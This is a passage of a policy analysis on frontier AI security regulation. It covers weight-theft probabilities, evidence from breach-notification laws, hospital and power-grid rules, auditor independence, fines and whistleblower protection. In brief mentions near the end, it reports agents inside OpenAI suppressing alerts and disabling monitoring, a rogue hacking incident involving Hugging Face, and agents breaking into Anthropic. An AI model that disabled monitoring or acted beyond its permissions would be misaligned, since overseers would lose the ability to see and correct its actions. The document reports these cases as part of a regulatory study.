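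On the other hand, developers have a commercial reason to protect their secrets, whatever the law requires, because a leak could wipe out a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. OpenAI, for example, had its own team looking for hidden microphones. A company with no rivals would lose less money from a leak, so in this respect competition makes developers more careful.

This motive is strongest for defending against rivals and industrial spies, who belong at SL3 on RAND's scale. It also fades sooner than the danger does, because a model that newer ones have replaced earns its developer little, while a stolen copy could still help somebody build a weapon. Left to themselves, competing developers will therefore probably pay for security close to SL3 and have much less reason to go beyond it.

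### The arithmetic of several targets

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights over some period, independently of the others. The chance that none of n developers suffers a theft is 0.95^n, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95^n. That is 14.3% for three developers and 22.6% for five. To bring the total back down to 5%, each of three developers would have to lower its own chance to 1.7%, and each of five to 1.0%. (The 5% is invented. Nobody has published a reliable estimate.)

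Improving security at the least secure developer usually helps most. If two developers each have a 2% chance of theft and a third has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one theft is 23.2%. Perfect security at the first two would lower this only to 20%, while halving the third's risk would lower it to 13.6%. The more secure developers also have less reason to improve when a rival is easy to steal from, since a thief can get a similar model there.

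These figures assume that a thief gains about as much from one company's model as from another's. If one developer is far ahead, its security matters most. The figures also assume that thefts are independent, which shared suppliers make unlikely. The leading developers buy many of the same chips and much of the same office software. Inc. Russia reports that many other companies use the programs through which Cathedral entered Anthropic. A single flaw in such a product could expose several developers at once.

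| Made-up case | At least one theft, three developers | At least one theft, five developers | All three robbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% risks | 14.3% | 22.6% | 0.01% |
| Same 5% each, but a shared flaw with a 2% chance causes part of it | 10.7% | 16.1% | 2.0% |
| Shared flaw adds a 2% risk to the independent 5% | 16.0% | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| Same 5% each, all from one shared flaw | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

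If each developer's own risk stays at 5%, a shared flaw lowers the chance of at least one theft, because the thefts tend to happen together. But with a 2% chance of a shared flaw, the loss of all three models becomes about 160 times as likely. If the supplier adds a new risk to the existing ones, both chances go up. A supplier that serves every leading developer is also a more attractive target than any one of them, so the added risk could be larger than an estimate based on its past record.

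### One project compared with several

In the example where each developer has an independent 5% risk of theft, a merged Western project would be safer than three separate developers only if its own risk stayed below 14.3%. Compared with five developers, the limit is 22.6%. The merged project would face different attacks from those on separate companies, so its risk may not be close to 5%.

Forethought sees security advantages in a single project. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money than any one company, and probably access to the government's best protection. But some security risks grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a project much larger than the separate companies combined could be easier to break into. It would also be a more tempting target, and rivals abroad might attack earlier, before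 its defences were ready.

Merging developers into one project could lose nearly all its security benefit if it gives attackers a stronger motive. Suppose each of three developers faces one serious attempt with a 5% chance of success, so the chance of at least one theft is 14.3%. If better protection at the merged project halves the success rate to 2.5% and attackers direct all three attempts there, the chance of theft falls to 7.3%. If the merger also leads them to make six attempts, the chance rises back to 14.1%. The thief would probably also get a better model, since the project would have combined the computing power of all three developers.

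Forethought concludes that a single project would be harder to steal from, but that more determined attackers might cancel out the gain. It expects a merger to protect more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to try and would have a stronger motive. That seems right, because a state, unlike a criminal group, can multiply its budget when the target becomes more valuable.

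Developers could also get better protection without merging. Forethought points out that the government could provide strong security to several developers or require it of them, and that cheaper technology could make it affordable for all of them. Companies that stand to make enormous profits from their models would have good reason to meet even a very demanding standard if they had to meet it to operate.

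## Do mandatory security rules improve security?

Nobody can yet measure how strict security rules affect frontier developers, because no developer has had to follow such rules for long. Hospitals, shops and power companies have had mandatory rules for ten to twenty years. Those rules seem to have helped organisations with weak security, but there is little evidence that they stopped skilled attackers.

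### Laws that make companies report breaches

Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. Supporters expected that people who heard of a breach could protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that companies that feared the publicity might spend more on security. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one.

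*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

The effect on identity theft may not have lasted. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) also found a fall of about 5% in identity theft between 2005 and 2010, but no significant effect over the whole period to 2019. It found no significant effect on the number of breaches or records exposed either.

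Vaaler and Greenwood describe these as precise findings of no effect, but the results in Vaaler (2023), *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working… But They Could*, are less certain. The main estimate is a 3% fall in the number of breaches, with a 95% range from a 23% fall to a 21% rise, so the data are consistent with a law that prevented a tenth of all breaches. Romanosky and colleagues also warn against counting breaches, because many become public only when a law forces companies to disclose them. As with reported AI incidents, the count can rise even if the law works. Research on individual companies did find significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect.

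The details of a data breach notification law seem to matter more than whether a state has one. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2023) studied each provision separately, comparing each state that adopted it with a weighted mix of other states where identity theft reports had previously followed a similar path.

| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| Companies must also notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
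| The duty to notify covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Companies must notify the people affected, or those people can sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Companies must give notice even if they conclude that the risk of harm is low | About 5% more |

Kesari concludes that market pressure alone is unlikely to deter breaches and that regulators matter because they investigate and recover damages. The last row is harder to explain. People who receive too many warnings may stop acting on them.

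These results suggest a way to close the gap in the California and New York laws, which require developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Developers could report every theft of weights confidentially to a regulator, without having to tell the public about every minor intrusion.

### Customers may not punish a breach

Publicity improves security only if a company loses something from it. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been stealing card numbers from customers of Home Depot, a US chain of hardware stores. They took 56 million over several months, and apparently the company had not noticed.

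Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for lost sales at 302 Home Depot stores after news of the chain's data breach. Angry customers could easily switch at the 188 stores that had a branch of Home Depot's main rival, Lowe's, within three miles, so sales there should have fallen further than at the other 114. Hydari and colleagues found no difference. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of up to 16%, but their count of customer visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The data cover only debit card payments through one bank and end about ten weeks after the news.

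Investors also seem to forgive breaches quickly. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but the effect soon faded.

Customers would have even less reason to leave an AI developer whose weights were stolen, because the thief would have taken the company's property rather than customers' data. A rule that relies on embarrassment is therefore likely to do less to protect weights than it did to protect card numbers.

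### What hospitals gained from compliance

US hospitals must meet federal rules on the security of patient data. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) studied 243 hospitals and found that compliance significantly improved actual security in those with immature security operations but made no difference in those with mature ones.

This supports the earlier point that a rule helps a careless developer most and may only take up time at a careful one. The rule could still be worthwhile when a thief needs to steal from only one developer. In the earlier example of three developers, halving the risk at the weakest one reduced the chance of a theft from 23% to 14%.

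Compliance also helped against some dangers more than others. In a federal programme to encourage electronic health records, hospitals attested to meeting a standard that included data protection. Kwon and Johnson's *Meaningful Healthcare Security* compared these hospitals with similar ones that had not attested. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation had no detectable link to breaches by malicious insiders, who are among the main worries at a frontier developer.

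Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found no fall in publicised data losses at hospitals that used encryption, and losses through internal fraud and missing equipment rose. Encryption needs careful management and does not stop misuse by employees who are allowed to read the data. These limits may help explain why Kesari found less identity theft in states whose laws cover encrypted data. Where a law exempts encrypted data, a company that uses encryption can avoid the duty to notify even if the encryption protected no one.

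*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013, and tried to separate hospitals that took security seriously from those that did security work for show. Over time, security spending reduced breaches only at hospitals that made security part of their daily routines. The researchers could not observe which hospitals did this, so they inferred it from how each hospital's breaches changed over the years and from traits such as size and ownership. The two groups are therefore partly a product of the statistical model.

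Serious security work was also slow to reduce breaches. In the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018), Emily Block, one of the researchers, says that hospitals that adopted security for show had fewer breaches than those that took it more seriously. A regulator that judged hospitals by their first year or two of breaches could therefore have rewarded the less serious ones.

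*How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) covers 2,386 hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested in security before a breach had security failures less often than those that invested in response to one. The benefit of investing early was smaller when hospitals did so under outside pressure. This counts against mandates, although hospitals that invest voluntarily are probably better run in other ways.

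### The power grid and defence contractors

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the US power grid are the closest parallel to a mandatory standard for AI developers. They have been compulsory since 2008 and carry penalties. They cover areas including staff training, access to control rooms and the security of suppliers.

Auditors from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) check some power companies every year. *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (FERC, 2025) reports that most of the companies' security procedures met the mandatory standards, but that possible violations and security risks remained. FERC (2024) reached the same conclusion. The auditors also recommended practices that the standards do not require, so a company could comply fully and still have known weaknesses.

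One finding by FERC staff resembles the problem with computing thresholds for AI models. A control centre must meet stricter rules if it runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation. Some companies left small generators out of the total, even though in some cases a single company ran more than 500 of them, with a combined capacity above the threshold. Those control centres could therefore lack the protections their importance called for. FERC staff had published guidance on this calculation in 2017.

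Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, interviewed 22 people who had applied, audited or written the grid standards. The interviewees acknowledged that the standards were important for security, but described heavy paperwork, auditors who interpreted the same requirement differently, and a drafting process so slow that some requirements were out of date. The industry writes the standards by consensus and FERC approves them, a process that favours small changes. The interviews were designed to find problems, so they cannot show how common those problems are or whether the standards' benefits justify the burden.

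Nobody seems to have settled whether mandatory rules improve security. *The effect of the NERC CIP standards on the reliability*, an article from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that companies have spent considerable money and effort on the standards, and asks whether any data support the assumption that the power grid is more secure as a result.

For years, US defence contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information declared their own compliance with 110 security requirements. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently applying even basic ones, such as multifactor login and strong passwords. In November 2025 the department began to phase in a programme that requires outside certification for many contracts. It is too early to tell whether certified contractors lose less data, but the 2019 audit is a good reason not to rely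 on an AI developer's own description of its security.

### Checklists and tests

A regulator can ask a developer to show that it has certain protections, or hire people to try to get past them. The second approach can find weaknesses that the first would miss. Cathedral's agents broke into Anthropic within 12 hours through its outside software, though an auditor with a checklist might have confirmed that Anthropic reviewed that software.

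A test for model weights could work similarly. The developer would take a worthless file the same size as its weights and store it exactly as it stores them, and a hired team with a fixed budget would try to copy it. For RAND's SL3, the team might be ten professionals with several months and $1 million. A developer would find it hard to pass on good paperwork alone. The test would also stay current without a change in the law, because the attackers would use whatever tools were available that year. The grid's standards, by contrast, can't be updated until the industry agrees on new wording.

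However, a team hired to test a developer's security can't blackmail an engineer, threaten a relative or spend years placing a spy in the company. Passing the test shows that the developer can stop a similar team, but a leading state agency is far more capable. Because a realistic test against such an agency is impossible, a regulator still has to require a short list of specific measures that experts have good reason to trust, such as hardware limits on outgoing data. Where realistic tests are possible, a developer that passes a demanding one could be excused from much of the paperwork, which would reduce the burden on companies that are already careful.

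Counting thefts would not replace a test, because a developer may never find out about the one theft that matters. A hospital with 20 minor breaches a year, by contrast, can learn from the trend.

### Why stolen weights are a harder problem

The evidence from other industries mostly concerns criminals who steal records in bulk and can move on to another company if one is hard to breach. A state that wants a particular model will keep trying, so modest security improvements are much less valuable against it.

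Suppose a spy agency makes 20 independent attempts to steal a developer's weights, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If a rule cuts each attempt's chance of success by a tenth, to 9%, which is as good as the best provisions in Kesari's study, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only to 85%. To bring it below 10%, the rule would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to about 0.5%.

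Damage from stolen model weights is also harder to undo. After a data breach, a bank can cancel stolen cards and customers can freeze their credit. Much of the benefit of notification laws probably comes from such precautions, since Kesari finds the largest effects for provisions that help consumers limit the harm. No one can disable or take back copied weights. An early warning would still be useful, because the operators of hospitals or power grids could prepare for attacks by someone with an unrestricted model.

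There are too few frontier AI developers to evaluate a security rule with the statistical methods used on hospitals, so any judgement about such a rule will have to rely on tests and inspections.

### How a rule can make theft easier

Security rules also create some risks, including those from giving outsiders access to model weights. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of helping a thief, knowingly or not. With 50 such people, the chance that at least one helps a thief in a given year is 4.9%. If an audit gives 20 outsiders the same access, the chance rises to 6.8%. The audit would then have to reduce other risks by about two percentage points to offset the increase.

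Most outsiders do not need that much access. They can work at the developer's premises, on its equipment, using software that lets them run the model but not copy it. Security auditors can read network plans in a guarded room and leave their notes there. Very few outsiders would then have to join the 50 people who can access the weights.

Reports to regulators are a second source of risk, because they put sensitive details on computers outside the company. Hydari and colleagues mention that in about 2022 California's Department of Justice exposed the names, ages and addresses of people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. The state's attorney general, who heads that department, also enforces SB 53. If a developer filed a full account of its defences with three states and the European AI Office, a thief would have four more places to steal it from. Giving regulators a summary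 and letting them inspect the details at the company would be safer.

Published descriptions of security can help or hinder an attacker. Angst and colleagues cite a study in which burglars avoided houses with an alarm sticker, whether or not there was an alarm. More sophisticated thieves may react differently. Hydari and colleagues cite research by Li and others in which security spending reduced breaches at less digital organisations but increased them at highly digital ones, because skilled hackers used the spending as a clue to where the valuable data was. Frontier developers are highly digital. A public ranking of their security would be worse, since thieves could use it to choose which company to try first.

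Redaction solves part of this problem, and the state laws already allow it. But a developer can also use it to hide poor security, so someone outside the company has to see the full text. Anthropic promised a check of this kind for its April 2026 risk report. Another option is FERC's approach to the electric grid, which is to keep each audit confidential and publish the lessons without naming the companies. That would work less well for frontier AI, because with three leading developers, readers could often guess which one a lesson came from. Publishing each lesson after the company has fixed the flaw would be safer.

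Fear of lawsuits can also keep useful findings secret. After a hacker took the data of more than 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank hired a law firm, which hired the investigators. According to Vaaler, this let the bank claim that the investigators' reports were confidential legal advice and keep them from regulators. He proposes limiting the use of such findings in court so that companies can investigate and report more openly, though victims who sued would have less evidence. AI developers could receive this protection only if they report promptly, which would give them a reason to come forward.

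### What governments can provide

Rules cannot secure some protections because companies lack the means to comply. A private employer cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service, and it does not know which developer a foreign agency is targeting. The SL5 standard raises the same concern about vetting.

Warning companies about their vulnerabilities is probably the cheapest way to help them. Hydari and colleagues cite a study by Zhuang and others in which companies improved their security after someone told them about their own vulnerabilities. For the electric grid, FERC says its Office of Energy Infrastructure Security shares ways to defend against advanced threats and has no part in enforcing the standards. This separation is sensible because a company will discuss its weaknesses more freely with people who cannot fine it.

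Government vetting would burden developers more. It takes time, could exclude some of the foreign researchers they depend on, and would give officials influence over whom a private company hires. Limiting it to the few people who can copy weights or know the most valuable training methods would reduce all three problems.

Secure buildings and specialised hardware mainly require money. In the earlier example, a $500 million measure was worth $200 million to the developer and $2 billion to society. A public contribution of a little over $300 million would make the measure worth buying for the developer, and the public would still gain far more than it paid.

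Government help can also weaken a company's own security efforts. Vaaler writes that notification laws may fail partly because companies insure themselves against attacks or leave the problem to law enforcement. A developer that expects the government to guard its weights may likewise spend less on the ordinary repairs that keep intruders out of its office software. And if help is voluntary, the developer with the weakest security may decline it. A government could address both problems by requiring every developer to take a realistic break-in test and paying for the expensive protections only at those that pass.

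## Who should check compliance, and what penalties deter?

Somebody has to judge whether a developer has passed a break-in test or followed its own framework. The developer could do this itself or hire an auditor. The government could instead assign or license the auditors, or send its own staff.

| Checker | What it can see | Who pays | What could bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, at any time | The developer; probably the cheapest option | Its managers want to release the model |
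| Auditor the developer chooses | Whatever the contract or the law allows | The developer | It wants the developer to hire it again |
| Auditor the government assigns or licenses | Whatever the law allows | A levy or fixed fee, plus the cost of supervising auditors | Lobbying; leniency, if developers can choose among licensed auditors |
| Government evaluators | Whatever the law compels, plus secret intelligence; in the US, mostly what developers volunteer | Taxpayers or fees | Political pressure; hopes of a job in the industry |

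### Developers and the auditors they hire

A developer's own staff know its systems best, but their employer wants to release models quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow a review or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Members of close-knit teams can also persuade each other to dismiss their doubts.

Outside reviewers may catch weak arguments that a company's own reviewers miss. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material from Anthropic, concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. The risk may still have been low, but Anthropic's own reviewers had accepted a weak argument for it.

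Companies that signed the September accord have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. OpenAI announced four evaluators in November, in the week that California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
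- METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, which makes it partly a consultant.

OpenAI has promised them source code, training data and unfinished versions of models where their work requires it. A year earlier, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

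Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that will have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This rule is sensible because an auditor that also has a larger contract with the company could lose that contract, as well as its audit fee, if it reports problems.

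METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked other evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. METR's critical review is evidence that it can be candid about Anthropic. SE Gyges's better argument is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

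Illinois will fix that weakness in 2028. An act passed by the state's General Assembly gives the auditor a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid it to take notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, though the act doesn't say whether a joint business group would count as a financial interest. The developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the audit's result.

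But the developer still picks the auditor, and can pick another the next year. The developer also sends the state only a redacted copy of the audit report, and the act appears to allow the redactions even when the attorney general asks for access. Officials may therefore have to rely on the auditor's judgment for the most sensitive findings, such as weaknesses in the protection of model weights.

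For an auditor, the hope of being hired again can outweigh the risk of being caught lying. In a hypothetical case, an auditor expects to earn $25 million from a developer over the next five years, and a harsh but honest report would raise its chance of losing that income by 50 percentage points. The honest report would cost it $12.5 million on average. A false report with a 10% chance of being exposed and destroying $50 million of its other business would cost only $5 million on average. Illinois's ban on results-based pay would not remove this incentive, which comes from future contracts.

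### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year study by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, compared plants under this system with randomly chosen plants under a reformed one.

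The reform made several changes at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so auditors no longer competed for clients. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The reform made them about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed.

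In both Illinois's audits and the accord's, the company chooses and pays its auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. Assigning auditors randomly and paying them centrally would be easy to adopt for AI. In the example above, an auditor that can't lose the client by being honest gains nothing by lying, so even a small chance of exposure would keep it truthful.

Repeat measurements are harder to carry over to AI regulation. A smokestack has a true emission level and a legal limit, and a second technician with the same instrument should get about the same number. A second team can likewise count the people who have access to a developer's model weights, check whether monitoring software was running, or repeat a test on the same version of a model. But no instrument can measure whether a risk is "very low" or a safeguard "appropriate". When METR disagreed with Anthropic, there was no agreed standard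 for deciding which was right.

For such questions, a regulator could have two teams judge the same evidence separately and publish their disagreements. It could also require developers to replace vague promises with measurable ones before the audit. Otherwise even an honest auditor can only confirm that a company followed a policy that requires very little.

Auditors also have to trust much of what developers show them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The best current auditing reaches the first level, which relies heavily on information from the company. The second requires deeper access and covers the whole organisation, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is technically feasible yet.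 An audit can therefore catch carelessness more reliably than deliberate concealment.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, propose giving private companies a larger role in regulation. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and compete to find cheaper and better methods. Regulators that failed to deliver the required outcomes would lose their licences.

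Private regulators suit a field in which nobody yet knows the best precautions, because they can change their methods faster than a legislature can. But if developers choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring each regulator's results. That could work for frequent harms such as fraud, but a lax regulator and a strict one could both go decades without a catastrophe, which would leave the government unable to tell them apart by their results.

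The government would need an earlier sign of quality. With a developer's consent, it could plant a known flaw in a test system and see which private regulators find it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of listed American companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It would also answer a question from Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, who asks who audits the AI auditors. (Her own firm sells such audits.)

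### Boeing and the limits of delegation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had given the software more power late in development, and the FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change.

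Brundage and colleagues conclude that the FAA left too much to Boeing and that commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. AI companies often update a system without letting outside evaluators test it again, which closely parallels Boeing's late change. An audit finding should therefore lapse when the developer makes a material change to the model or its safeguards.

The case doesn't show that all delegation fails. Air travel became very safe while manufacturers' employees did much of the checking. But the FAA had detailed standards and decades of crash investigations. An AI regulator that delegated as much would have neither, so it would be even less likely to notice what a developer had left out.

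Government evaluators avoid this dependence if they can do the technical work themselves. British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But American developers can decline such tests, and the June executive order only invites them to share a model for up to 30 days. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would place government evaluators inside the companies.

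Brundage and colleagues would prefer private auditors to do most of the checking under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and that giving one institution all the oversight concentrates too much power. Several of them work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, so they have an interest in this proposal. Rajeev Gupta, a cofounder of the insurer Cowbell, also doubts that the government can oversee frontier models alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that he instead proposes a joint public-private body, funded by the developers and backed by a regulator's authority.

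A mixed system looks best on this evidence. Private auditors could do the routine checks if a public body assigned and paid them, and a smaller government team could repeat a sample of those checks and handle anything that requires secret intelligence.

### Too few people to do the checking

All of these outside checks need specialists, who are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that the organisations testing frontier models for safety probably employed only a few hundred people to do it. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. There are many more conventional security auditors, but few of them know how to assess the protection of model weights.

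Demand has since jumped because several companies now want evaluators in their offices at the same time. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder with so few organisations, especially as each has its own speciality. A regulator could choose at random from the two or three competent in a given subject, but it would have to exclude any that also consulted for the developer.

Salib reports a critic's objection that there might be too few auditors for New York's original RAISE bill to work. Requiring audits can increase the number of auditors, since few people train for an audit that nobody requires. Illinois's governor signed its law about eighteen months before the audit requirement begins, which gives organisations time to hire. But the accord gave companies only three months, and a deadline that comes before there are enough auditors encourages superficial work.

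Funding oversight is easier than staffing it. A levy of 0.1% on $50 billion in annual sales, roughly what OpenAI takes in, would raise $50 million a year, more than half the British institute's budget. The Illinois act already makes large developers pay the state's costs of administering it. If a levy funded audits, developers would also no longer pay their own auditors directly. Insurers could pay for audits instead. They have a reason to want accurate ones, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but some refuse to cover harm from AI.

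### What a fine costs OpenAI

Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026, so the larger fine equals about half an hour of the company's revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover would be about $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

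A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the saving exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The table shows how high that chance must be for the maximum fine to deter a single violation.

| Saving from the violation | Illinois, first violation ($1 million) | Illinois, later violation ($3 million) | EU maximum ($1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 17% | 0.03% |
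| $2 million | Never deters | 67% | 0.13% |
| $20 million | Never deters | Never deters | 1.3% |
| $500 million | Never deters | Never deters | 33% |

If an audit cost $2 million, a developer could save money by skipping its first one and paying the fine, though everyone would know it had skipped the audit. A violation that brought a major release forward by a few weeks could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so Illinois's fines could deter it only if the state counted hundreds of separate violations. Even the EU's maximum fine is far smaller than the gain from secret cheating in a race for a very large prize.

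The EU's actual fines will also be smaller than the maximum. If a typical fine were $150 million, a tenth of the maximum, and regulators caught one violation in ten, the expected penalty would be $15 million. That would not deter a company that could save $20 million by breaking the rules.

The original RAISE bill allowed penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Salib defended its caps as too low to ruin the companies it covered. An opponent of the bill had complained that the fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. Setting fines as a percentage of turnover largely avoids both problems. Such fines would still have little effect on a developer with no sales, but a legislature could base that developer's fines on its research spending instead.

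### Penalties other than fines

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went beyond the small fines in SB 53 when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

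Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, about two minutes of OpenAI's sales. The total could be far higher if the court counted each user whom OpenAI misled as a separate violation.

The other demands are more serious. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones. Taking those profits has the advantage that the penalty grows with the temptation to take risks, but it is too weak by itself, because a company that loses its gain only when it gets caught still comes out ahead on average. The suit may take years, but it already shows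 that developers face some legal risk for careless testing even where AI laws don't address it.

In the complaint, Bonta also uses OpenAI's own October disclosure against it. The company had reported that agents inside OpenAI suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises companies to consider the role of legal privilege. A developer that takes this advice too far will ask its auditors fewer questions.

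Reducing fines for companies that promptly confess violations would help. If confessing cuts the fine by 80%, a company expects to save money by confessing whenever it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 20%.

Reputation is an unreliable substitute for penalties. Home Depot's data breach had little effect on its sales, and customers may never learn that a developer broke a promise. Private lawsuits have a limited role because the Illinois act gives individuals no right to sue over violations, although it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Victims of a catastrophe could sue, but the damages would exceed what any developer could pay.

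Personal liability would penalize the people who make the decisions, whereas a company's fine falls on its shareholders. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users and has not established that an executive is liable for breaking a frontier safety rule. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the audit report but does not require the chief executive to sign it, although American law requires a chief executive's signature for company accounts. Adding that requirement would cost almost nothing. However, harsh personal penalties could make executives prefer not to know about violations.

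Companies fear losing access to a market most. Thirty days without sales would cost OpenAI about $4.1 billion, well over a thousand times the largest Illinois fine. The 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX likewise cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, compared with the criminal fine of about $244 million it agreed to over the aircraft in 2021. But developers know that regulators will hesitate to suspend sales over small violations, because a suspension also hurts customers.

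### Employees who report violations

Raising the chance of detection deters as much as raising the fine, and the people most likely to detect a violation already work for the developer. Suppose 50 employees know about one and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.2%, the total falls to under 10%. (Real employees influence each other, so the first report may be the hardest to get.)

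Illinois will bar developers from retaliating against employees who tell the state, a federal authority or certain managers about a violation or a specific danger of catastrophe. Large developers will also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors every quarter. But these protections cover only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a model's weights were exposed would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

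The act's list of protected recipients does not include outside auditors or evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, auditors learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them. Adding official auditors to the list would protect such conversations, and giving them a secure channel would address developers' legitimate worry about leaks.

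Rewards could also persuade more people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. When rewards are a share of the fine, small fines weaken detection as well as punishment. At the same rates, the reward from a $3 million Illinois fine would be at most $900,000, which may not compensate a senior researcher for a lost career and unvested shares.

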